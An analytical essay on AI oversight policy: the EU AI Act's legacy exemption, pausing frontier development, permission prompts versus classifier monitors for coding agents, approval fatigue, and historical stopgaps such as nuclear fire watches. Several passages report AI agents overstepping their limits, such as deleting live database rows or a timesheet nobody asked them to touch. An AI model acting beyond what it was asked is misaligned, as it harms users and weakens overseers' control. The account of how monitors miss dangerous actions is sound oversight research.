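The European Union's AI Act applies less strictly to systems already in use. After an amendment in 2026, its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Article 111 exempts systems on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have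 until August 2027 to comply.

An employer that starts screening job applicants with a program in November 2027 can keep using it for years without meeting the Act's requirements for logging and human oversight. A competitor that buys a newly released program in January 2028 gets no exemption. The exemption spares owners from rebuilding something that was lawful when they bought it, but it gives them a reason to avoid changing old designs, because even a redesign that made oversight easier could bring the whole system under the full rules.

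Nobody has to apply for this exemption, so it produces no list of the systems that rely on it. The American policy, M-25-21, at least requires an official to sign each waiver, but it covers only federal agencies. The AI Act also binds private companies and allows regulators to fine them.

### Staff who use AI anyway

If the insurer holds back its agent, some clerks will probably use AI without permission. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and reported in 2025 that almost half of employees who used AI admitted breaking company policy with it. Some had put sensitive company information into public tools. An organization that bans AI can therefore end up with employees using it without the organization's knowledge and without any controls.

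A clerk who pastes a claimant's letter into a public chatbot exposes private information, but the chatbot cannot pay anyone. An agent that operates the clerk's screen can, and on a mainframe with one shared account nobody could tell that the agent, not the clerk, had made the payment. So besides announcing a rule, the insurer should block unapproved agents on its computers and give clerks an approved tool for reading letters and drafting replies, which would remove much of the temptation to use unapproved ones. The objection is a good argument against banning all AI, but a weaker one against withholding the power to make payments.

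### Rivals who do not wait

A rival that connects its agent first may process claims more cheaply and win customers. But if the rival's agent pays out £20 million by mistake, the rival bears most of the loss, and the insurer can learn from the mistake. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, differ from the insurer because the worst harms from a careless competitor could reach everybody.

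Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Anthropic's concern is that the others would not carry on as before. If losing a careful competitor raised the risk from each of the other four to 2.5%, the pause would achieve nothing:

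1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 9.6%

With these invented numbers, a pause helps unless it makes every other developer about a quarter more dangerous, so the disagreement is about how much a pause would change the risk from other developers. Anthropic's policy explains how a pause could make them more dangerous but doesn't estimate by how much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race. If so, a pause might also make the other four developers safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but maintains that a leading company has more power to raise its competitors' standards.

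The length of the hold matters too. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

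The most direct answer to the problem of rivals is to make everyone wait. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law to limit its pace. One proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on itself. Under an American law, no American company would fall behind another by waiting, but developers elsewhere could continue unless their governments agreed to something similar.

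### What waiting costs

Delay has a price even without rivals. Suppose the agent would save the insurer £50,000 a month and the gateway takes six months to build. Waiting costs £300,000. Connecting the agent immediately puts £20 million at risk, so the two choices cost the same on average when the chance of that loss during the six months is:

£300,000 ÷ £20 million = 1.5%

Waiting is cheaper if the chance is above 1.5%. The insurer would struggle to show that the chance was lower, because it would be connecting a new agent to a system with no payment limits and no undo. If the agent saved £500,000 a month, the threshold would rise to 15% and the answer would change.

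Delay can harm other people as well. Claimants wait longer if the insurer has too few clerks, and a hospital that holds back a program for spotting tumours may miss some that the program would have found. M-25-21 allows for such cases by permitting a waiver when a safeguard would increase the overall risk. The delay also has no limit if nobody can build the required control. Waiting for Security Level 5 in 2024, for example, would have amounted to an indefinite ban, and anyone who wanted that should have argued for it openly.

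The insurer can avoid much of the cost by holding back only the agent's power to act. The agent could read each claim and draft a decision while a clerk enters the payment. This would save some labour immediately and let the insurer measure how often the agent makes mistakes. If clerks checked a random sample of 3,000 drafts and found no serious errors, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below one in 1,000, provided later claims were similar. But clerks who see the agent's answer first may simply agree with it, so they should decide the sampled claims before seeing the drafts.

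## Can human approval replace a missing technical control?

An agent that only drafts decisions saves a clerk some typing. Many organizations want more, so they let the agent act but require it to ask first. For example, the agent prepares a payment, then waits for a clerk to approve or refuse it. Engineers call this request a permission prompt. It is a popular substitute for a missing control because the software that runs the agent can display it without any change to the old system. The insurer could add one this week.

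Having a clerk approve each payment appears to replace several missing features. The clerk can refuse a payment of £2,000, which sets a limit. The software can save the clerk's name with each decision, which creates a record. A mistake the clerk catches never reaches the overnight run, so nobody has to undo it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which write and run software. Of these, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could reach and only 20% logged or audited what it did.

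All of this assumes that the clerk will notice a bad payment.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier reviews proposed actions in the user's place and sorts them into acceptable and risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on people.

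A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

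Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The rest of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
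| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might want to keep both checks. Together they would have stopped 137 + 6 + 800 = 943 commands:

943 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding human approval would have stopped six more, but people would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands.

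People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Security specialists call this decline approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see a dangerous command, and the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

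### How far to trust the comparison

The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary users because the testers were not working on their own code. A developer who has spent a month on a project knows which files matter and has a strong reason to protect them. The figure could also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and real work has deadlines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

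The commands were probably easy for the classifier, because its developers built it to block "clearly dangerous" commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier, harder test, on which the classifier did less well. The test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff asked for, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action by hand.

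False alarms matter too, because a check that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. In the earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is low enough for practical use.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, wants customers to leave it running for longer, and chose which results to publish. A modest bias could not reverse a split of 800 to 6, but an independent team might well find a smaller gap. The software developer Simon Willison also pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% still lets 11% through.

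Anthropic's data from real users support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is little evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they evidently read some requests much more closely than others.

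The company also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the two modes may trigger flags at different rates. Suppose Anthropic flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 automated ones (2.4% of 3,000) would contain serious harm, which reverses the result. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

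### Why people approve what they should refuse

Psychologists found a similar weakness, called *automation bias*, long before AI agents existed. It is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to notice only what it points out, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it were more likely to miss the problem than those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though their instruments contradicted it.

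Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this research to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They point out that an agent's user has to both get the work done and check the agent, and every refusal delays the work. They also revive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare case the machine can't handle. An insurance clerk who has approved an agent's payments for two years may no longer remember the policies well enough to spot a wrong one. This is a position paper with no new experiments, so it can't show how quickly such skills fade.

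Many prompts also give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

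A prompt on the insurer's mainframe would have the same defect if it showed only a transaction code, a claim number and "£480". The clerk would also need to see the policy, the claimant's letter and any earlier payments on the claim. The prompt itself needs nothing from the old system, but a good decision may require information that the system cannot easily supply.

Warning people about the danger does not seem to be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also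 reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, come from a sample that does not represent all developers, and don't show that knowledge makes anyone careless, but they make it hard to believe that a training course would solve the problem.

### What the law expects of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk uses have yet to take effect, relies heavily on human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the organization using the system to carry out, or do both.

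The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, detect when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The developer must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

A permission prompt provides only part of this. The insurer's clerk could refuse a payment, but could not reverse one after the overnight run or stop that run safely halfway through. Human oversight under Article 14 therefore depends on some of the technical features that an old system lacks, and cannot simply replace them. The article might not apply to the insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the payment of travel claims. It is still a useful description of what an overseer needs.

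Its requirement on automation bias is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognizes the bias. An organization could train its staff, file the certificates and still have reviewers who catch one in seven dangerous actions.

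Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers haven't seen each other's answers. Both will have seen the system's answer, though, so they may share a bias.

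Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies can do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow its use.

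Green wrote about software that advises officials on matters such as bail and benefits, not about agents that ask to run commands. But Anthropic's experiment is the kind of evidence Green wanted agencies to collect, and its result supports Green's suspicion. The main difficulty with Green's proposal is its standard of proof. Officials also make mistakes without software, so an agency should only have to show that officials using the software do better than the realistic alternative, not that they catch every mistake.

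### Fewer and larger decisions

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that permission prompts are a poor test of it. Hardly anyone will read a request to list a folder's contents after dozens like it, but people may think hard about a plan for an afternoon's work. The 39% rejection rate for plans partly supports this. It shows that users read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

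Developers can greatly reduce the number of actions a person must approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects, and a second AI model reviews any request to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A person would previously have had to approve the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer route for 4 of the refused actions, and the other 3 went to a person.

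It would be natural to assume that someone who sees 3 requests will judge them better than someone who sees 720, but OpenAI did not report a test of that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a milder version. The participants did not work in software, and they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model handled 8 harmless actions itself and sent the participant only the other 10, including all seven that overstepped. That group blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not produce better decisions. (A third group, which set standing rules in advance, did worse than both.)

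Both rates are far above Anthropic's 13.6%, and the study's design probably explains much of the difference. More than a third of the actions overstepped, every prompt described the action in plain language, and participants spent only about two minutes on the decisions. Approval fatigue had little time to develop, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 could not reduce it much. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Thirty of the 34 people who saw every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 also let it permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

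Reviewing finished work is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and the researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

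The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so slowing everyone down would not necessarily double the catch rate. Skill also helped. The seven programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

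Large decisions therefore seem to get more attention than small ones, but a reviewer also needs time, knowledge and something to check the work against. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some of its actions without close review, only slightly below the 67% among other developers. Diffs, which show line by line what has changed, give a reviewer something specific to examine. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review.

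### Where to put the approval

Human approval works better as an addition to a technical control than as a replacement for one. Suppose one of the insurer's clerks has an hour a day to approve the agent's 40 daily payments. That allows 90 seconds each, barely enough to open the file. If the clerk sees only six, each gets ten minutes, enough to read the letter and the relevant part of the policy. The other 34 go through without a person's approval, which is safe only if the gateway's caps keep errors within what the insurer can tolerate.

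Which six are chosen matters more than the number. Developers in the survey sensibly wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). The insurer's equivalents would be a payment to a new bank account and a claim that depends on a policy clause with two plausible readings. The best time to ask for approval is during the gateway's 24-hour hold.

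*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. The insurer's prompt might show the clerk that the payment will go to an account added yesterday, and that nobody can recall it after tonight's run. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from a quick approval should give it, so a clerk with a daily target for settled claims should not approve them.

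A classifier could choose the six payments. It reads the agent's request before the agent sends it, so it needs no more from the mainframe than a permission prompt does. But a classifier built for programmers' commands would not cover travel insurance, so the insurer would have to build or buy one that does and test it on real claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

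The insurer should also measure how well its clerks catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's actions and counting how many the reviewer catches. The gateway could add false payments to the clerk's queue and discard them afterwards, whatever the clerk decides. If clerks caught 18 of 20 planted errors in a month, the insurer could be about 95% confident that their true catch rate was between 68% and 99%, at least for errors like the planted ones. The catch rate would also give an assessor a number for the "similar level of defence" that the payment card rules require but do not define.

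Planted errors might also keep people alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the effect wears off almost at once. Testing staff in secret is also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. The insurer should tell its clerks about the practice and use the results to change the queue or schedule a break. If the clerks catch only 3 of 20 planted errors, the insurer should set the gateway's limits as though nobody were reviewing the payments.

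## Do temporary substitutes get replaced?

Once the gateway is running and clerks are checking the riskiest payments, the insurer has less reason to replace its mainframe quickly. The case for compensating controls depends on somebody regularly reviewing each substitute and eventually retiring it. The payment card rules do require an assessor to re-examine every substitute each year. Four industries have kept temporary substitutes long enough to show whether people do review and retire them.

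### Fire watches at nuclear plants

In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) reports that the fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, told older plants to protect at least one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown. A plant could keep its two sets more than 20 feet apart, with fire detectors and sprinklers in the area. Or it could enclose one set in a barrier that resists fire for three hours, or for one hour if the area had detectors and sprinklers.

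Many plants wrapped their cables in materials that turned out to resist fire poorly. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a test in which a wrap rated for an hour failed in less than ten minutes. To compensate, plants used *fire watches*, people who look for signs of fire and raise the alarm. Some stay in one place, and others make rounds, often once an hour.

An hourly patrol is a weak substitute for a good fire wrap. A fire that starts at a random moment burns for an average of 30 minutes before the next patrol. If the wrap lasts ten minutes, the patrol arrives in time for about one fire in six (10 ÷ 60). Smoke detectors improve those odds in plants that have them.

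GAO visited one plant that had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. In its guidance, the NRC told plants to make repairs as quickly as possible but set no time limit, and it had no central list of long-running stopgaps. GAO recommended a maximum duration, with deadlines for plants that exceeded it. The NRC replied in April 2009 that adequate stopgaps give comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". It argued that plants have several layers of fire protection and that its inspectors check a sample of the stopgaps. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. Yet *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory MEasures for Nuclear Power Plant FIRE Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, a 2015 study for the NRC, says that a compensatory measure "is not a permanent replacement for a regulatory requirement".

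The NRC can point out that no fire since 1975 has threatened an American reactor's safe shutdown, but its argument depends on the patrols staying adequate, and some did not. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, inspectors found in 1995 that workers had redefined a "continuous" watch as a visit every 15 to 20 minutes. Two decades later, the NRC issued an order about the same plant after seven people deliberately skipped hourly rounds and falsified the logs. Four contract workers did the same at the Farley plant in late 2011, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. Nuclear Engineering International's *US NRC proposes fine for NPP fire watch violations* reports that the agency also proposed a $140,000 penalty for violations at Browns Ferry itself.

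Deadlines eventually ended many of the stopgaps. In 2004 the NRC offered plants an alternative set of rules that let them analyse where fire was most dangerous and concentrate on those areas. The agency eased enforcement for plants that kept to their application dates, and wrote a completion deadline into each licence. Progress was slow at first. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) found that, at plants that had kept the old rules, the number of areas with stopgaps older than 18 months rose during the second half of 2011. But operators at one plant that was switching to the new rules said the changes would end their long-term stopgaps, which were mostly fire watches. The NRC has now approved 27 of the alternative programmes, according to its *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*.

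Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in 2015 that about a third of American reactors met neither set of rules. *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* (Lochbaum, 2017) put the number at a dozen by May 2017, some of which had used stopgaps for decades. The two counts may not be comparable. Browns Ferry was in the first but not the second, although its deadline had probably not yet passed. Its licence gave it until the end of its second refuelling outage after October 2015, and outages there typically came every two years.

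Lochbaum and a fellow campaigner petitioned in 2017 for a maximum duration for compensatory measures. The NRC refused again in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020), but said it would consider enforcement against any plant that missed the deadline in its licence. Under the alternative rules, a plant could end a fire watch by installing better protection or by showing, through its own analysis, that the area did not need it.

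### Patrols in buildings with dangerous cladding

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017 and drew attention to flammable cladding on other blocks. Residents of British flats normally stay put during a fire elsewhere in the building, because the walls and doors should contain it. Flammable cladding undermines that advice, so until the owner removes it, everybody may have to leave at once, and guards or alarms are needed to wake them. Many buildings had a *waking watch*, guards who patrolled every floor day and night.

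The housing ministry collected prices for guards in 2020, and MHCLG's *Building Safety Programme* (2021) reported a median of £11,361 a month per building, or £137 per home. The sample was not random, so national figures may differ. A common fire alarm does part of the guards' job for far less. The ministry found that one guard cost more than an average alarm system within three to seven months. At one London site with 191 homes in four blocks, a wired alarm would have cost £96,000. At the quoted prices, two guards in each block would have cost more than that within six weeks.

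Many buildings still paid for guards, partly because the owner or manager chose the stopgap but the bill often went to leaseholders, who own their flats but not the building. The London Assembly counted 590 buildings in the capital that needed a patrol, at a combined £16,000 an hour, or about £140 million a year. The government then created a £30 million fund for alarms. By September 2023 it had approved £29.7 million for 367 buildings from that fund and a successor, according to DLUHC's *Building Safety Programme Monthly Data Release* (2023).

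The alarms were a cheaper stopgap than the one they replaced, and the cladding stayed up. In August 2021, London had 1,006 buildings with a plan to evacuate everyone at once, though not all of them had patrols (London Fire Brigade, 2021). By May 2026 the number was 1,653 (Mercer, *Terrorism, wildfires and battery blazes*). It rose because inspections kept finding more unsafe buildings, so the increase does not show that nobody was making repairs. Nationally, repairs were finished on 1,672 of 4,411 buildings with unsafe cladding (38%) by June 2026 (Loc, 2026, *Nearly half of unsafe cladding buildings await remediation*).

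For years no general law set a deadline for repairing unsafe cladding. In December 2024 the UK government set a target of finishing repairs on taller buildings in its funding schemes by the end of 2029. A bill now before Parliament would add criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. Outside inspection has also delayed repairs. The building safety regulator was taking 33 weeks to process approvals in autumn 2026, according to *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026).

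### Exceptions on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security rules for the continent's main power grid. Some equipment cannot meet them, such as an old protective relay that may not accept a long password or run antivirus software. When the US energy regulator approved the first full set of rules in 2008, it required a formal process for such cases. The owner had to get approval for a *technical feasibility exception*, protect the equipment in another way in the meantime, and have a plan and timetable for eventually complying.

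On paper, this is the best-designed stopgap of the four. Exceptions normally had an expiry date, though NERC's rules also allowed open-ended ones with periodic review. Regional auditors could check the substitute protection, and owners who broke the rules could face large fines. NERC also had to report to the regulator each year on how often owners used exceptions, why they used them and what they did instead. The reports did not cover what the substitutes cost.

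Owners filed thousands of exceptions in the early years, but a new version of the rules made many of them unnecessary in 2016. Some requirements now applied to a whole system instead of each device in it, and others required only what a device could do. An owner with an old relay could then comply without changing the relay or applying for an exception. In 2024 NERC proposed similar wording for the requirements that still allowed exceptions. The 2016 change avoided paperwork about equipment that nobody could fix, but it also made a fall in the number of exceptions poor evidence that the equipment got better.

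### Automatic braking on American railways

American accident investigators began recommending automatic train control in 1969, after two trains collided in Connecticut. In the modern version, *positive train control*, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, the signals and the speed limits, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Railways that had not installed it relied on drivers to watch the signals. In September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, was sending text messages and passed a red signal. The collision killed 25 people. Within weeks Congress required railways to install automatic braking by the end of 2015 on the main passenger lines and on lines that carried the most dangerous chemicals.

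The railways were not ready. They had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and make different companies' systems work together. The industry put the total cost at around $15 billion. In 2015 several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals when the deadline passed, because running those trains would be illegal. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed the equipment and begun testing. It also required progress reports, which the railway regulator published, and let the regulator fine companies that missed their own milestones.

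The system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of required route by the end of December 2020, five years late. People died because of the delay. In December 2017, a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at nearly 80 and derailed, killing three people. The new system was not yet operating on that line. Installation was also dangerous. Two months later, a railway in South Carolina switched off its signals to install the new equipment. Its crew left a switch in the wrong position, and a passenger train ran into a parked freight train, killing two people.

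### What went with an ending

| | Fixed date | Running cost | Outside inspector | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire watches | In individual licences, decades after the rules | Low compared with the repair | Present throughout | For skipped rounds and, later, missed dates | Many ended, some after decades |
| Waking watches | Target of 2029, set in 2024 | High, but often paid by leaseholders | Approvals slow | Criminal penalties proposed in 2026 | Alarms replaced many patrols, and most cladding work is unfinished |
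| Grid exceptions | Usual, with open-ended ones allowed | Not published | Regional auditors | Large fines | Rule changes removed many |
| Automatic braking | End of 2015, then 2018 or 2020 | No separate bill | Published progress reports | Fines for missed milestones | Finished everywhere in 2020 |

Of the four, only the railways have completed the permanent fix everywhere, and they had a legal deadline, public milestones and fines. The deadline alone was not enough, since Congress postponed it. Penalties also have to be ones the authorities would really impose. Everybody knew that stopping the trains would have hurt passengers more than the companies. Fines for missing a milestone were easier to impose.

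The NRC's inspectors worked at the plants throughout, but they made less difference than one might expect because their job was to check that the fire watch was adequate, not to ask why it was still there. An annual review of a compensating control can have the same weakness.

A visible running cost encourages an owner to take the cheapest step that stops the bill, which may not be the permanent fix. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported a central estimate of £16.6 billion for repairing 9,000 to 12,000 buildings, or roughly £1.4 million to £1.8 million each. The median waking watch costs about £136,000 a year, so it would take more than ten years of patrols to match the price of the repair, but only months to match that of an alarm. At a nuclear plant the difference could be even greater. Officials at one reactor told GAO that a proposed sprinkler requirement, along with other planned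 rules, could cost them $12 million. If one fire watch post costs $40 an hour around the clock, it takes 34 years to spend that much:

$12 million ÷ ($40 × 24 × 365) ≈ 34 years

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another, or from the effects of each repair's size and difficulty. But they do show that a stopgap may not end even if everyone calls it temporary.

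### Why people get used to a stopgap

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave one standard explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage them, but it did on early flights. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the rings still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. Each safe return made some damage seem normal, so the next, slightly worse case looked like a small change from the last one rather than a large departure from the design. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. It was hard to notice from inside because the people involved mostly followed their organization's procedures.

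In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, so it drifts towards the third. Both pressures are there every day, but people may not find the third boundary until they cross it. Extra safeguards can hide it further, because an error that a second safeguard catches has no visible effect.

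Waterford's redefinition of "continuous" fits Vaughan's account, and the low cost of a patrol compared with a $12 million repair fits Rasmussen's. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. Under Vaughan's, somebody should keep comparing the present arrangement with the original requirement instead of with last year's arrangement. Under Rasmussen's, the owner should make the danger visible before an accident happens, or increase the pressure for safety with deadlines and fines.

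Both accounts explain accidents better than they predict them. Twenty years without harm is not enough to show whether keeping a stopgap was a drift towards disaster or a sensible judgement that the risk was small. NRC officials told GAO in 2008 that many of the stopgaps at nuclear plants covered problems that posed little risk. To tell drift from sensible judgement, an owner has to measure whether the safeguard still works, for instance by checking patrol logs against door records or planting false payments in a clerk's queue.

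### Standing permissions for AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents have accumulated exceptions much faster than the nuclear industry did. Someone tired of permission prompts in Claude Code can write an *allow-rule*, a line in a settings file that approves a type of command in advance. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands, which control the computer directly. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that could not continue for a year without exceeding 100%.

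Some rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent list a folder's contents. Others approve far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic puts the share with rules for all shell commands at 5%, and the share with rules for general-purpose languages such as Python at another 43%. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited power. If they are shares of the people with rules, about 24% of all users did.

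An allow-rule has none of the features found in the temporary measures that ended. It has no expiry date, no required outside inspection and no fine for keeping it, and it saves its owner time instead of costing money. Even the waivers that US agencies grant for high-impact AI leave a record with a responsible official. A programmer may write a rule for one afternoon's work and forget it for years. We would therefore expect the share to rise even if each rule made sense when it was written, so the rise doesn't prove that users are becoming more careless.

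Anthropic has partly reversed this with a product change. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, the software ignores the broadest rules. A software company can suspend millions of such exceptions in one update, which no nuclear regulator could do. But the rules stay in the settings file until someone deletes them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

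Larger organizations can accumulate exceptions in several safeguards at once. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI laboratory whose coding agents work on the laboratory's own software. They used an industrial safety method for finding how ordinary variations, each within acceptable limits, can add up to a dangerous result. In their model, one set of policies governs the programmers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring.

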